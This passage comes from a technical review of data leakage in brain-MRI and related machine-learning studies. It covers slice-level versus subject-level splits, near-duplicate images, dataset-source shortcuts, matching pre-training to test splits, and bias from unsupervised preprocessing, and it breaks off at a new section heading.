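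The slice-split networks even did slightly better on AIBL and OASIS. This may be due to chance, or to the fact that a slice-level split lets a network train on some slices from all 466 people instead of all the slices from four-fifths of them.

Leakage can still harm a project even if the final network is no worse. If every candidate scores 1.00, the validation set cannot show which design is better or when to stop training. Wen and colleagues could see the error only because their test sets contained different people. If they had also drawn their test data by slice, they would probably have measured an accuracy close to 100%. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* compares both splits on a set of Alzheimer's slices from Kaggle. Test accuracy was 99.2% when the split was by slice and 79.3% on 53 people kept entirely separate.

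### High accuracy on random diagnoses

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the inflation on several datasets. Their study was prompted by a paper that had reported 96% accuracy for detecting Alzheimer's disease and whose code split the data by slice. They used the same 200 people from OASIS and added 200 from ADNI. They also used two datasets of people newly diagnosed with Parkinson's disease and healthy controls, with 200 people from the public PPMI study and 34 from a hospital in Versilia, Italy. They drew ten random groups of 34 from the OASIS data to examine the effect of dataset size.

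As a control, they gave each of the 200 OASIS participants a random diagnosis, so no network could do better than chance on new people.

They used eight slices per person and trained three networks on each dataset, once with each kind of split. The table gives slice-level test accuracy, averaged over the three networks.

| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
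| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 67.0% | 96.7% | 29.7 points |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 68.4% | 95.8% | 27.4 points |
| OASIS, small groups | 34 | 55.4% | 99.2% | 43.8 points |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 47.7% | 94.8% | 47.1 points |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 49.4% | 95.5% | 46.1 points |
| OASIS, random diagnoses | 200 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 43.7 points |

When diagnoses were assigned at random, the networks still classified 95% of the slices correctly if the data were split by slice. They could have done this only by matching test slices to training slices of the same person. The Parkinson's results look much the same. When the data were split by person, the Parkinson's networks found nothing in the scans that distinguished patients from healthy people, so all of their apparent accuracy came from leakage.

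A simple formula accounts for most of the pattern. Let a be the network's accuracy on new people, and let q be the share of test slices for which it recognises the person and therefore gives the right diagnosis. For the remaining slices, suppose it does as well as it would on a stranger. Then:

score with leakage = q + (1 − q) × a

inflation = q × (1 − a)

In the random control, a is 0.5 and the score is 0.948, so q is about 0.90. With that value of q, the predicted scores for the three real datasets with 200 people are 96.7% for OASIS, 96.8% for ADNI and 94.8% for PPMI, all within about one percentage point of the measured scores.

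The formula also shows why leakage inflates test scores most when the task is hard: the worse a network is at detecting the disease, the more errors it can correct by recognizing patients. In the OASIS data, using fewer people made the networks worse at the real task but slightly better at the leaky one, perhaps because 34 people are easier to tell apart than 200. A team with a small dataset could therefore get its highest test score from a model that is poor at detecting the disease.

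The gap in these experiments may be larger than usual. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted badly, often fitting the training slices perfectly, and that better training might have raised their accuracy on new people. Wen and colleagues' slice-based network scored higher, 0.76 on the ADNI test set, though it combined all of a person's slices into one diagnosis.

### Smaller gains on brain tumours

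The inflation can be much smaller. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) used a public collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patient IDs. Each slice shows a meningioma, a glioma or a pituitary tumour. They found no exact duplicates, so they could study patient overlap separately from copied images.

They trained four networks with two versions of five-fold cross-validation. One kept all of a patient's slices in a single fold. The other assigned slices at random, with the same number of each tumour type in every fold, which split the slices of 224 of the 233 patients across more than one fold.

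| Network | Balanced accuracy, patients kept apart | Balanced accuracy, patients mixed | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.043 (0.024 to 0.067) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.046 (0.028 to 0.069) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.063) |
| DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.032 (0.014 to 0.053) |

Mixing patients raised balanced accuracy by 0.032 to 0.046. The gains were about the same when the researchers repeated the comparison for two of the networks with new splits and random starting points. Patient overlap also made the networks' probabilities look more reliable. The average gap between ResNet50's confidence and its accuracy fell from 3.2 percentage points with patients kept apart to 0.3 with patients mixed.

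Comparing the share of errors that disappears is more informative than comparing the four-point gain here with the 30-point gain in the Alzheimer's data. These networks were already right about 93 or 94% of the time, so recognition could only correct the remaining 6 or 7%.

| Study and task | Error, people kept apart | Error, people mixed | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, Alzheimer's (validation) | 21% | 0% | 100% |
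| Yagis and colleagues, Alzheimer's (OASIS, 200 people) | 33.0% | 3.3% | 90% |
| Brookshire and colleagues, Alzheimer's (EEG) | 47.0% | 0.2% | over 99% |
| Brookshire and colleagues, seizures (EEG) | 34.9% | 20.9% | 40% |
| Li and Oluwadare, tumour type (ResNet50) | 6.1% | 1.8% | 70% |

By this measure, leakage had a large effect on the tumour networks too. Mixing patients removed between 56% and 70% of their errors.

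To find out why, Li and Oluwadare then kept the test slices fixed and changed only the training set. One version included other slices from the test patients, and the other replaced those with the same number of slices from different people with the same types of tumour. If recognising patients is the reason, a model trained on the first version should do better, and its advantage should grow as more of the test patients appear in the training set.

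When the training data included slices from all eligible test patients, ResNet50 gained 0.059 in one fold and 0.002 in another, and DenseNet121 gained 0.045 and 0.019. Only the 0.059 gain remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the gains did not increase steadily as the researchers added slices from more patients.

Even a clear result would not have shown that the networks recognised individuals. Two slices from one patient also share a scanner, its settings, the surrounding anatomy and the position of the tumour, and the experiment could not separate these. When the researchers hid the tumour, the networks still identified its type with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.93. The rest of the image therefore contains a lot of usable information, but this could be about the person, the scanner or the tumour's location.

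### When removing duplicates changes nothing

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger tumour collection that is popular on Kaggle. Nickparvar built the collection by merging three older datasets, including the one Li and Oluwadare used. Of the 1,600 images in the official test set, 460 (28.8%) have a near-duplicate in the training set, meaning the same scan resized or saved in a different way.

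Nine networks trained on the official training set were each scored twice, on the full test set and on the 1,140 test images without near-duplicates. Excluding the images with near-duplicates raised balanced accuracy by only 0.009 on average. The best network scored 0.950 on both sets.

Removing the near-twins could not have lowered the best network's score by much. Even if it had classified all 460 correctly from memory, an overall score of 0.950 would mean 0.930 on the rest, a drop of only two points. The weaker networks provide a better test. ResNet-50 scored 0.874 on the full set, so memorising every near-twin could have inflated its score by five points. Its score instead rose to 0.894 when the near-twins were removed.

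Vangala and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The near-twins may be as hard to classify as other images, or harder. Twelve rounds of training on randomly altered images may have been too few for the networks to memorise individual scans. Or the task may be so easy for other reasons that memorising adds nothing. They tried to measure how hard the near-twins were using two models that had never trained on these collections, but the near-twins were easier than other images for the biomedical model and harder for the general-purpose one.

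Removing near-duplicate images also leaves most of the patient overlap in place. The Kaggle files have no patient IDs, but the researchers could trace 201 of the test images to the original dataset, which has them. Of these, 192 (95.5%) came from a patient with at least one other slice in the training set. If the untraceable images are similar, the researchers compared two leaky test sets. Li and Oluwadare compared a leaky split with a clean one and retrained the networks for each, so it is not surprising that they found a difference.

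Another study of the Nickparvar collection supports this explanation. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, Asare (2026) removed test images that had near-duplicates in the training data or came from a patient known to be in it. On the remaining 773 images, the accuracy of six networks fell from 94.5–95.6% to 90.3–91.7%. That drop of about four points is close to Li and Oluwadare's gains, but it is weaker evidence because the smaller test set may contain a different mix of tumour types, which affects plain accuracy.

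Vangala and colleagues found a more basic problem than patient overlap. All the tumour-free images in the test set come from one of the three merged datasets, and the images with tumours come from the other two. The researchers trained a simple classifier using only properties of the image files, such as file size, pixel dimensions and compression settings. It separated images with and without a tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for ResNet-50 and 0.989 for the best network.

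The networks did not have access to the file properties, because the software resizes every image before a network receives it. But resizing and compression leave traces in the pixels, and a network could use those to identify an image's source dataset. The 0.959 shows how much information the source contains about the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of that information the networks used. A high score on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise a tumour, even if the test set contains no duplicates of training images and no scans from training patients.

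The measured effect of leakage depends on how many errors the model would make without it and on which form of leakage a team removes. Separating training and test data by patient matters most when the task itself is hard and all images of a patient have the same label. Deleting copied images from the test set may have little effect if other slices from the same patients remain in training, or if a model can predict an image's label from its source.

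### What published accuracies can show

Young and colleagues compared accuracy with the risk of leakage across 44 studies of Alzheimer's disease. The 27 low-risk studies, which confirmed that they had split their data by person, reported accuracies of 66 to 90%. The 11 with unclear methods reported 85 to 96%, and the six high-risk studies reported 95 to 99%.

Leakage would produce this pattern, but the studies also differ in their patients, tasks and types of data (MRI, EEG, speech, or blood-flow and metabolic imaging), and 35 of the 44 did not adjust for differences in age, sex or scanner. The 19-point gap between the average low-risk and high-risk study therefore does not measure leakage. The only direct comparison the review cites is from Yagis and colleagues, where one network scored 94% on the OASIS data with one split and 66% with the other.

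The review also reports that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. Practice may well have improved, but the earlier figure represents two out of three studies, which is too small a sample to establish how common leakage used to be.

### Checking a dataset for leakage

The first check is to list the subject IDs in the training, validation and test sets and confirm that no ID appears in more than one. The lists should come from the files that the training program loads, because a processing step after a correct split can undo it. If the IDs are missing, a team may be able to recover them by matching images to an earlier release, as Vangala and colleagues did.

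It can be unclear whether different IDs belong to the same patient. In the dataset Li and Oluwadare used, some IDs end in a letter, and removing the letters would merge 42 IDs into 18. The dataset's author advised treating the 42 as separate people, but Li and Oluwadare could not check this against the hospital records. When they left out the 734 slices from groups of IDs that might be one patient and were split across folds, ResNet50's gain was 0.050, so a few misidentified patients probably do not explain their result.

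A search for duplicates needs a negative control, a dataset known to have none. Vangala and colleagues first tried a perceptual hash, which reduces each image to a short code and flags pairs with similar codes. It flagged 63% of the tumour test images, but it also flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection where direct comparisons of files and pixels found no duplicates. Scans of the same body part in the same position look too much alike for this method to distinguish them from duplicates.

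They replaced it with a stricter comparison. Each image becomes a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values, from which the program subtracts the average before scaling the grid to a standard length. For two such grids, u and v, the similarity is:

similarity = u_1 × v_1 + u_2 × v_2 + … + u_4096 × v_4096

Two copies of an image score 1, even if one is brighter or has more contrast. With a threshold of 0.98, this method flagged 460 tumour images and no chest X-rays. At 0.995, it still flagged 432 tumour images, which suggests that most of the flagged pairs are real copies. No such search can prove that a dataset has no copies, because cropping or rotation can hide them. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore want collections to record where each scan came from, and they have published the codes of their own scans for other teams to check against.

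Training on data with nothing to learn tests the whole procedure at once. One such dataset is Wen and colleagues' artificial set of noisy copies of one brain, where any score clearly above 0.50 points to a fault. But if the noise differs randomly from voxel to voxel, neighbouring slices of an artificial person share no individual features, and the test may miss a slice-level split. Yagis and colleagues' method of giving real people random diagnoses reveals that mistake better, because it keeps the natural resemblance between a person's slices. All of a person's scans must get the same random diagnosis. If each slice got its own, recognising the person wouldn't help the network predict it.

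The last check is a header-only baseline like Vangala and colleagues' file classifier, which takes minutes and needs no special hardware. It has to use the same split as the network. On the chest X-rays, file properties predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation within the training set, but only 0.496 on the official test set, so the shortcut in the training data was useless on the test images. A low score is only partly reassuring, because re-saving every image in one standard format would make the headers uninformative but could leave traces of the original source in the pixels.

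## How should pre-training splits be matched to downstream splits?

Checking that no subject is in both the training and test sets is enough only if training starts from random weights. Many networks for brain scans start instead from the weights of an earlier round of training, called pre-training. Researchers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on labelled scans for the task they care about (the downstream task). If a test subject's scans were in the pre-training data, the network has already trained on that person, however carefully the researchers split the fine-tuning data.

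A clean test therefore needs a rule that covers every stage:

(people used in pre-training ∪ people used in fine-tuning) ∩ people in the test set = ∅

The symbol ∪ merges two lists, ∩ gives the people who are on both, and ∅ means that there are none. "Used" includes validation, because a person's scans influence the weights if they help decide when pre-training stops.

### Kinds of pre-training

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a scan into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the scan from that list. After training, researchers discard the decoder and attach new layers that turn the encoder's output into a diagnosis. Wen and colleagues gave their encoder the same convolutional blocks as their whole-brain classifier, so they could use its weights directly in the classifier.

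A masked autoencoder has a harder task because it receives only part of the scan. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026) divide a scan of 144 voxels per side into 5,832 small cubes, hide three-quarters of them, and train the network to fill them in. The loss is:

loss = average over hidden voxels of (predicted brightness − real brightness)²

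They also test latent prediction, in which the network predicts a numerical summary of each hidden region instead of its voxels. A related method, contrastive learning, trains a network to produce similar summaries for altered copies of one scan and different summaries for different scans. All these methods are self-supervised, meaning the training targets come from the scans themselves, not from a doctor.

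If a team pre-trains a network on its whole archive and splits the data afterwards, the test subjects' scans are no longer new to the network. This form of the late split described earlier may or may not raise the test score. Teams may overlook the problem because self-supervised methods need no diagnoses.

Supervised transfer uses labels in both pre-training and fine-tuning. The pre-training labels can be unrelated to medicine. Wen and colleagues, for example, started their slice-based network from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, which can't include a test subject's brain scan. A team can also pre-train a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people, then adapt it to a harder diagnosis. If a test subject was in the pre-training data, the network has already trained on both that person's scan and a diagnosis.

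A network can be pre-trained in several rounds. To classify sMCI against pMCI, Wen and colleagues pre-trained an autoencoder, used it to initialize an AD classifier, and used that classifier to initialize the final one. A test subject could have entered the training data at any of these steps.

### A control who appears in both tasks

Suppose a team has scans from ten people. Ada, Ben, Clara, David and Elena are cognitively normal (CN), Priya and Quentin have AD, and Mara, Noor and Omar have MCI. The team wants to distinguish MCI from CN, but the differences are subtle, so it first trains a network to distinguish AD from CN, using all seven people in those two groups. It then sets Ada and Mara aside for testing and fine-tunes the network on the other six people with MCI or CN.

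Only Mara's result is a fair test, because she had no part in the first task. The network trained on Ada's scan in that task, with the label CN, which is also the right answer in the second. The second split looks correct on its own because it keeps both of them out of the fine-tuning data.

This kind of leakage affects only the controls, the only group in both tasks, so it can raise specificity without changing sensitivity. Suppose both would be 0.70 on new people, every test control was in the first task, and the fine-tuned network still recognises half of them. By the earlier leakage formula, specificity rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85, and balanced accuracy rises from 0.70 to about 0.78.

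To repair the split, the team assigns each person to a fold once, before either task begins:

| Fold | Cognitively normal | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Mara (MCI) |
| 2 | Ben | Noor (MCI) |
| 3 | Clara | Omar (MCI) |
| 4 | David | Priya (AD) |
| 5 | Elena | Quentin (AD) |

When fold 1 is the test fold, the team keeps Ada and Mara out of training for both tasks. It pre-trains the network on Ben, Clara, David, Elena, Priya and Quentin, fine-tunes it on Ben, Clara, David, Elena, Noor and Omar, and tests it on Ada and Mara. If the team needs validation subjects, it takes them from folds 2 to 5 in both tasks. The team then repeats the process for each remaining test fold, starting from random weights each time. Folds 4 and 5 each contribute only one control to the final test, so the team pools the predictions from all five folds before it calculates balanced accuracy.

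Wen and colleagues suspected this kind of biased transfer in one of the 32 studies they reviewed, but the study did not describe the transfer clearly enough for them to be sure. Their suspicion did not apply to the study's result on the first task, which was distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people.

Patients can also be in both tasks if their diagnosis changes. Suppose a man has MCI in 2012 and AD in 2015. If a team labels each scan by the diagnosis at that visit, his 2015 scan can train the AD network and his 2012 scan can test the MCI network. Wen and colleagues included only people who had AD at their first visit in the AD group. People who progressed from MCI to AD stayed in the MCI group, so nobody was in both the AD-against-CN data and the sMCI-against-pMCI data.

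### Why cross-validation makes this harder

Now suppose the team pre-trains one autoencoder on all ten people and uses its encoder in every round of cross-validation. In each round, the encoder has already trained on the test subjects' scans, including Ada's and Mara's in round 1 and Ben's and Noor's in round 2.

Leaving fold 1 out of pre-training prevents leakage only in round 1, because the encoder is still trained on the eight people other than Ada and Mara. With one permanent test set, the team could leave the same people out of pre-training permanently. In cross-validation everybody is eventually a test subject, so an encoder pre-trained on any of the ten will have been trained on a test subject in at least one round.

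The mistake is easy to miss in the code because the cross-validation loop may separate the subjects correctly in every fold yet load the same pre-trained weights each time.

### Three remedies

A team can pre-train on a separate cohort that shares no subjects with the downstream data. It can also pre-train a new encoder for each fold without that fold's test subjects (fold-nested pre-training), or set aside one test set before doing anything else. The table compares these options for a team with 500 diagnosed people that plans to use either five folds or a test set of 100.

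| Remedy | Encoders to pre-train | How many of the 500 each encoder can use | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pre-training cohort | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| Fold-nested pre-training | 5 | 400 | 500 |
| One test set removed first | 1 | 400 | 100 |

A separate cohort is the simplest solution, and the easiest to check, if the team can get one. However, the encoder then learns nothing from the 500 downstream subjects, and the other cohort may differ in age, disease or scanner. The team can avoid some of these differences by drawing both groups from the same study, if it is large enough.

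Fold-nested pre-training wastes the fewest scans but takes the most computing. Let one unit be the cost of pre-training a single encoder on all the available scans, and let f be the share of those scans that comes from the cross-validated subjects. Each of the k encoders leaves out one fold, so the total cost for the same number of epochs is:

cost = k × (1 − f/k) = k − f

If all the scans come from the 500 people, f is 1 and training five encoders takes four units of compute. If the 500 people supply only a tenth of a larger collection, it takes 4.9 units, and each fold-nested encoder uses 98% of the scans. A single encoder that left out all 500 people would take 0.9 units and use 90% of the scans. Fold-nesting would therefore take more than five times as much compute to use another 8% of the scans. It makes most sense when the downstream subjects are a large part of the pre-training data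 and the network takes little compute to train.

Setting aside one test set before pre-training also requires only one encoder, but the accuracy estimate is less precise. For a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is 0.040 with 100 test subjects and 0.018 with 500. If the team pre-trains the encoder on all 400 remaining subjects and then compares designs by cross-validation among them, the encoder has already trained on every validation subject. It still hasn't seen the test subjects, but the validation scores may be too high and may favour the wrong design.

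### How Wen and colleagues matched their splits

Wen and colleagues avoided both problems by combining two of these remedies. After removing the ADNI test subjects, they used the fixed five folds described earlier for both the autoencoder and the classifier, so in each fold neither was trained on the validation subjects. The autoencoder could use more people than the classifier because it needed no diagnoses. Before the AD-against-CN task, for example, it trained on everyone in the training set, including those with MCI. Wen and colleagues also made sure that none of those MCI subjects was in the test set for sMCI against pMCI.

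Autoencoder pre-training raised the whole-brain network's average validation score for AD against CN from 0.80 to 0.82. The individual folds varied much more than that:

| Fold | Without pre-training | With pre-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.83 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.83 | +0.09 |

The changes average about one percentage point (the published averages differ by two because of rounding), with a standard error of roughly three. These results are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or a small loss. Wen and colleagues called the difference small but used autoencoder pre-training in all their later 3D networks. They ran only their best models on the test sets, so there is no test result for the version without pre-training.

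Three earlier studies had reported much larger gains, of 5 to 10 percentage points, from autoencoder pre-training. Wen and colleagues suspected leakage in all three and concluded that a significant benefit was still unproven. In one, they found both a late split and images of the same person in more than one set. In the other two, they suspected only the second fault.

Overlap between the training and test sets would inflate scores both with and without pre-training, so it doesn't necessarily explain a gain from pre-training. But pre-training might make a network better at recognising individual people, which would raise its test score and look like better diagnosis only if the same people appeared in both sets.

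### Three clean encoders for chest X-rays

The most thorough comparison of these remedies uses chest X-rays instead of brain scans. In *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection*, Işık and Eren (2026) trained networks to compare two X-rays of the same patient, taken up to 180 days apart. The networks classify each of 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, as absent from both images, new, resolved or still present.

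The data came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one US hospital. In it, 14,043 patients had a usable pair of X-rays, and each contributed one pair. Another 32,486 patients had only one frontal X-ray study, so they could not contribute a pair and were a natural separate cohort for pre-training.

Işık and Eren started the same network from three kinds of encoder:

- The ImageNet encoder had trained only on photographs.
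- The disjoint encoder had also trained on X-rays of the 32,486 patients with a single study.
- The fold-nested encoders, one for each of five folds, had trained on X-rays of paired patients from the other four folds.

Pre-training on X-rays was supervised, with the encoder learning to recognise the 14 findings in single images. The researchers pre-trained six encoders in total, one disjoint and five fold-nested.

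Patients were assigned to folds once, in a single fold map that every later step used, including the choice of patients for pre-training. Before each pre-training run, an assertion (a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false) checked that no patient permitted for pre-training was in the held-out fold. The patients whose data determined when to stop pre-training also came from the permitted group.

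The table shows how well the networks identified resolved findings, measured by AUC. It covers the seven findings with the most data.

| Finding | ImageNet | Disjoint | Fold-nested | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.817 | 0.837 | 0.843 | 0.026 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.012 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.784 | 0.018 |
| No finding | 0.736 | 0.757 | 0.743 | 0.021 |
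| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.708 | 0.731 | 0.725 | 0.023 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.690 | 0.713 | 0.708 | 0.023 |
| Lung opacity | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.014 |

The spread between the highest and lowest AUC averages 0.020. The disjoint encoder did best on six of the seven findings, but it learned from 32,486 patients, compared with about 11,200 for each fold-nested encoder. The result therefore doesn't show that a separate cohort is inherently better. Işık and Eren repeated the downstream training with five random seeds but pre-trained each encoder only once, so some of the spread may come from chance differences in pre-training. They treat the comparison as a robustness check and do not rank the three methods.

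The study's main question was whether the earlier X-ray helps. Adding it raised the AUC by 0.18 to 0.37 when the network had to separate resolved findings from those absent in both images. This comparison used the fold-nested encoders, so patients shared between pre-training and testing can't explain the gain.

The study does not measure how much such sharing would inflate a score, because none of its three kinds of encoder had trained on the test patients. Their agreement shows only that the choice among them mattered little here. Measuring inflation would require another encoder that had also trained on the test patients, with the total number of patients kept the same so that extra data could not explain a higher score.

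### How recent brain-scan models reserve subjects

For several brain-scan models from 2026, researchers set aside the downstream subjects before pre-training. Ergün and colleagues pre-trained on 58,781 scans from 8,769 people in seven collections, including ADNI. They first set aside 496 ADNI subjects, whose scans made up about 15% of the ADNI data they used. After pre-training, they ran five-fold cross-validation within this group. Because none of the 496 had been in pre-training, they could use the same encoder for all five folds.

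They lost little data with this arrangement, since they had nearly 18 pre-training subjects for every reserved ADNI subject. They compared four versions of pre-training, each lasting 300 epochs on four high-end graphics processors, so fold-nesting with five folds would have required 20 pre-training runs instead of four.

For NACC, another large Alzheimer's collection, Ergün and colleagues used 75% of the eligible subjects for pre-training and reserved 25%. They divided the reserved group into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, so the final test set held just under 4% of the eligible subjects. They kept two other collections, one of brain tumours and one of autism, out of pre-training completely. They published the subject IDs for every stage, so other teams can reproduce the split.

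*A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which no subject was in both the pre-training data and the 20 downstream datasets. A foundation model is a network pre-trained on a broad collection of data for use in many tasks. Within each downstream dataset, the researchers reserved 20% for testing and ran three-fold cross-validation on the rest. When they reduced the labelled data to a half or a quarter, they left the test set unchanged.

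Pre-training can safely include subjects from the downstream training split, because the model is not tested on them. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) divided each downstream functional MRI dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test subjects, and excluded only the validation and test subjects from pre-training.

Ye and colleagues were stricter in their final comparison. They used some datasets to choose two models, fixed those models, and tested them on other datasets that they had left out of pre-training entirely. They acknowledge that they had already reported results on the test datasets earlier in the study, although those results played no part in choosing the models.

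According to their computing records, pre-training took about 9,464 GPU-hours across more than 40 training runs, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Training five encoders for each run, one per fold and each with the same amount of training, would have taken about 47,000 GPU-hours, which is why few teams would repeat pre-training for each fold.

These exclusions protect only a team's own models. Ye and colleagues compared theirs with six versions of existing models, using weights that other developers had released. If any of those had trained on the test subjects, the comparison would favour the existing model. Such overlap could therefore hide a real improvement, but it can't explain a new model's lead.

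Other safeguards mainly keep downstream labels, rather than test subjects, out of pre-training. In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained encoders on 20,000 scans from 26 datasets and tested them with five-fold cross-validation on several tasks. Their pre-training used no downstream labels, fold assignments or test results. This is a weaker guarantee than reserving subjects, because it doesn't by itself keep a test subject's images out of the pre-training data. Searching the pre-training and downstream data for identical files can find a copied scan, but it will miss a second scan of the same person.

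### When a public checkpoint does not list its subjects

Many teams download a checkpoint, a file of weights trained by someone else, and can't repeat the pre-training. Developers often name the datasets they used but not the individual subjects. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), for example, lists 17 pre-training datasets with the number of recordings from each, and tests the model only on datasets outside that list. A list of datasets is enough for this kind of test. But if the test subjects come from ADNI and the list includes ADNI, a team without the subject IDs should assume that the checkpoint was trained on all of those subjects.

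The same scans can appear under different dataset names. Liu and colleagues found that one model's list of pre-training datasets included a single cohort, the Healthy Brain Network, under nine identifiers. Someone who searched that list for a tenth identifier of the same cohort would find no match. Vangala and colleagues found that 2,670 of the 3,264 images (82%) in one brain-tumour collection were exact copies of images in another collection with a different name. The team therefore needs to trace each dataset back to the hospital or study that made the scans.

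Statistical tests can check a model for signs of exposure, but they produce false alarms. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied such tests to four models that answer questions about medical images. One test checks whether a model treats the questions differently in their published order than when shuffled, which could mean that it trained on the published file. The test flagged one model on a set of pathology questions, but the researchers attributed this to the published order, which groups questions about the same microscope slide, and did not count it as evidence of exposure. The test also relies on text, so it would not work on an encoder that only processes scans.

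A safer approach is to test on people whose scans the developers could not have had. The FOMO25 competition did this by testing on private hospital scans, while the 60,529 scans that Munk and colleagues provided for pre-training were public. A team without private scans can use data released after the checkpoint, but only from people who are new to the study, because a scan that ADNI adds this year may come from a volunteer whose earlier scans have been public for over a decade.

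If no such people are available, the team can run the same downstream experiment with an encoder known not to have trained on the test subjects, such as one trained on ImageNet or on the team's own reserved split. If the public checkpoint does better, the cause could be better pre-training or exposure to the test subjects, so the team should report its score as possibly affected by overlap.

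## Does pre-training on unlabelled test scans inflate results?

Excluding test subjects from pre-training leaves fewer scans to train on, takes more computing time, or both, so a team needs to know how much harm including them would do. Some researchers conclude that unlabelled test scans leak little information because self-supervised pre-training uses no diagnoses, while others count any use of test data as leakage.

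Researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable to use unlabelled test data before evaluation. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, quote a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which allows researchers, for example, to pick the 1,000 measurements that vary most across all 50 samples before cross-validation, because the choice doesn't involve the labels. The organisers of RAFT, a text-classification competition, went further and encouraged entrants to pre-train on the unlabelled test texts, according to Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*. Dubey also quotes researchers who criticised a rival method's higher score because part of that method had trained on the test set.

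### Images, labels and shared hospitals

People disagree partly because they use the word "exposure" for three different situations. Mara, the test subject with mild cognitive impairment in the earlier example, can be used to illustrate them.

If the network trained on Mara's scan with her diagnosis, it can recognise her and repeat the diagnosis, as with a slice-level split.

If the network trained on Mara's scan without her diagnosis, it has not learned to link the two, so recognising the scan doesn't directly help it predict her diagnosis. Training on the scan can still help indirectly, because the encoder may summarise her brain more accurately than that of someone outside the training data. The classifier would then get more accurate information about the test subjects than about future patients.

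The network may also have trained on scans of other people from Mara's hospital and learned the traces that the hospital's scanner leaves in images. If so, the result on her scan is a fair estimate of the network's performance at that hospital, but probably too optimistic for others.

A study can easily cross the boundary between the first two situations by accident. If the fine-tuning data include a second scan of Mara, the network is trained on her diagnosis after all. Written text can also act as a label, because a radiology or pathology report often states the diagnosis.

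### How unlabelled data can bias a score in either direction

Moscovich and Rosset define the bias of a procedure as:

bias = average of (validation error − error on new people)

The average is over many possible datasets. A negative bias makes the model look better than it is, and a positive bias makes it look worse. If the researcher determines every processing step using only the training set, the bias is zero. If data from people in the validation set influenced a step, those people are no longer interchangeable with new people, even if nobody used their labels.

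Their main example is the one the textbook uses. Each person has many measurements, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them. The researcher calculates how much each measurement varies across the training and validation people combined, and keeps those that vary most. The researcher then fits a linear regression to the training people and tests it on the validation people.

This filter favours measurements that happen to vary a lot among these particular people. The kept measurements therefore tend to have more extreme values in the validation set than they would in new people, and the discarded ones have less extreme values. If the measurements are uncorrelated, the prediction error has two parts:

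average squared error = error from kept measurements + error from discarded measurements

The first part arises because the regression estimates the weights imperfectly, and it grows when the kept measurements have extreme values. The second arises because the model ignores the discarded measurements, which also affect the outcome. In the validation set, the filter makes the first part too large and the second too small.

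Suppose each part is off by 5%, and the discarded measurements contribute an error of 10 in new people. With a large training set the regression estimates the weights well, and with a small one it estimates them badly:

| Training set | People tested | Error from kept measurements | Error from discarded measurements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | New | 2.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Large | Validation | 2.1 | 9.5 | 11.6 |
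| Small | New | 30.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Small | Validation | 31.5 | 9.5 | 41.0 |

The same filter makes the model look slightly too good in the first case and slightly too bad in the second. Moscovich and Rosset simulated the procedure with 100 measurements and 15 to 45 training cases, and with 1,000 measurements and 20 to 150 training cases. They conclude that the bias can be large and can lead a researcher to choose a worse model. Across the three kinds of preprocessing they studied, the sign and size of the bias depended on every part of the set-up, including the data, the model and the sizes of both sets.

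An autoencoder is much more complicated than a variance filter and is closer to principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few weighted sums, roughly as an autoencoder with only linear layers would. Moscovich and Rosset cite a 2015 study of gene-activity data by Hornung and colleagues, in which cross-validation gave overly optimistic results when the principal component analysis included the held-out samples. A different step, which puts measurements from different samples on a common scale, caused no substantial bias. So using unlabelled test data can inflate a score, but does not always do so.

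The practice is also common outside medical imaging. Moscovich and Rosset looked at a year and a half of issues of the journal *Science* and found 20 papers with cross-validated predictions. In seven of them, the whole dataset was processed before it was split.

### A controlled test on text

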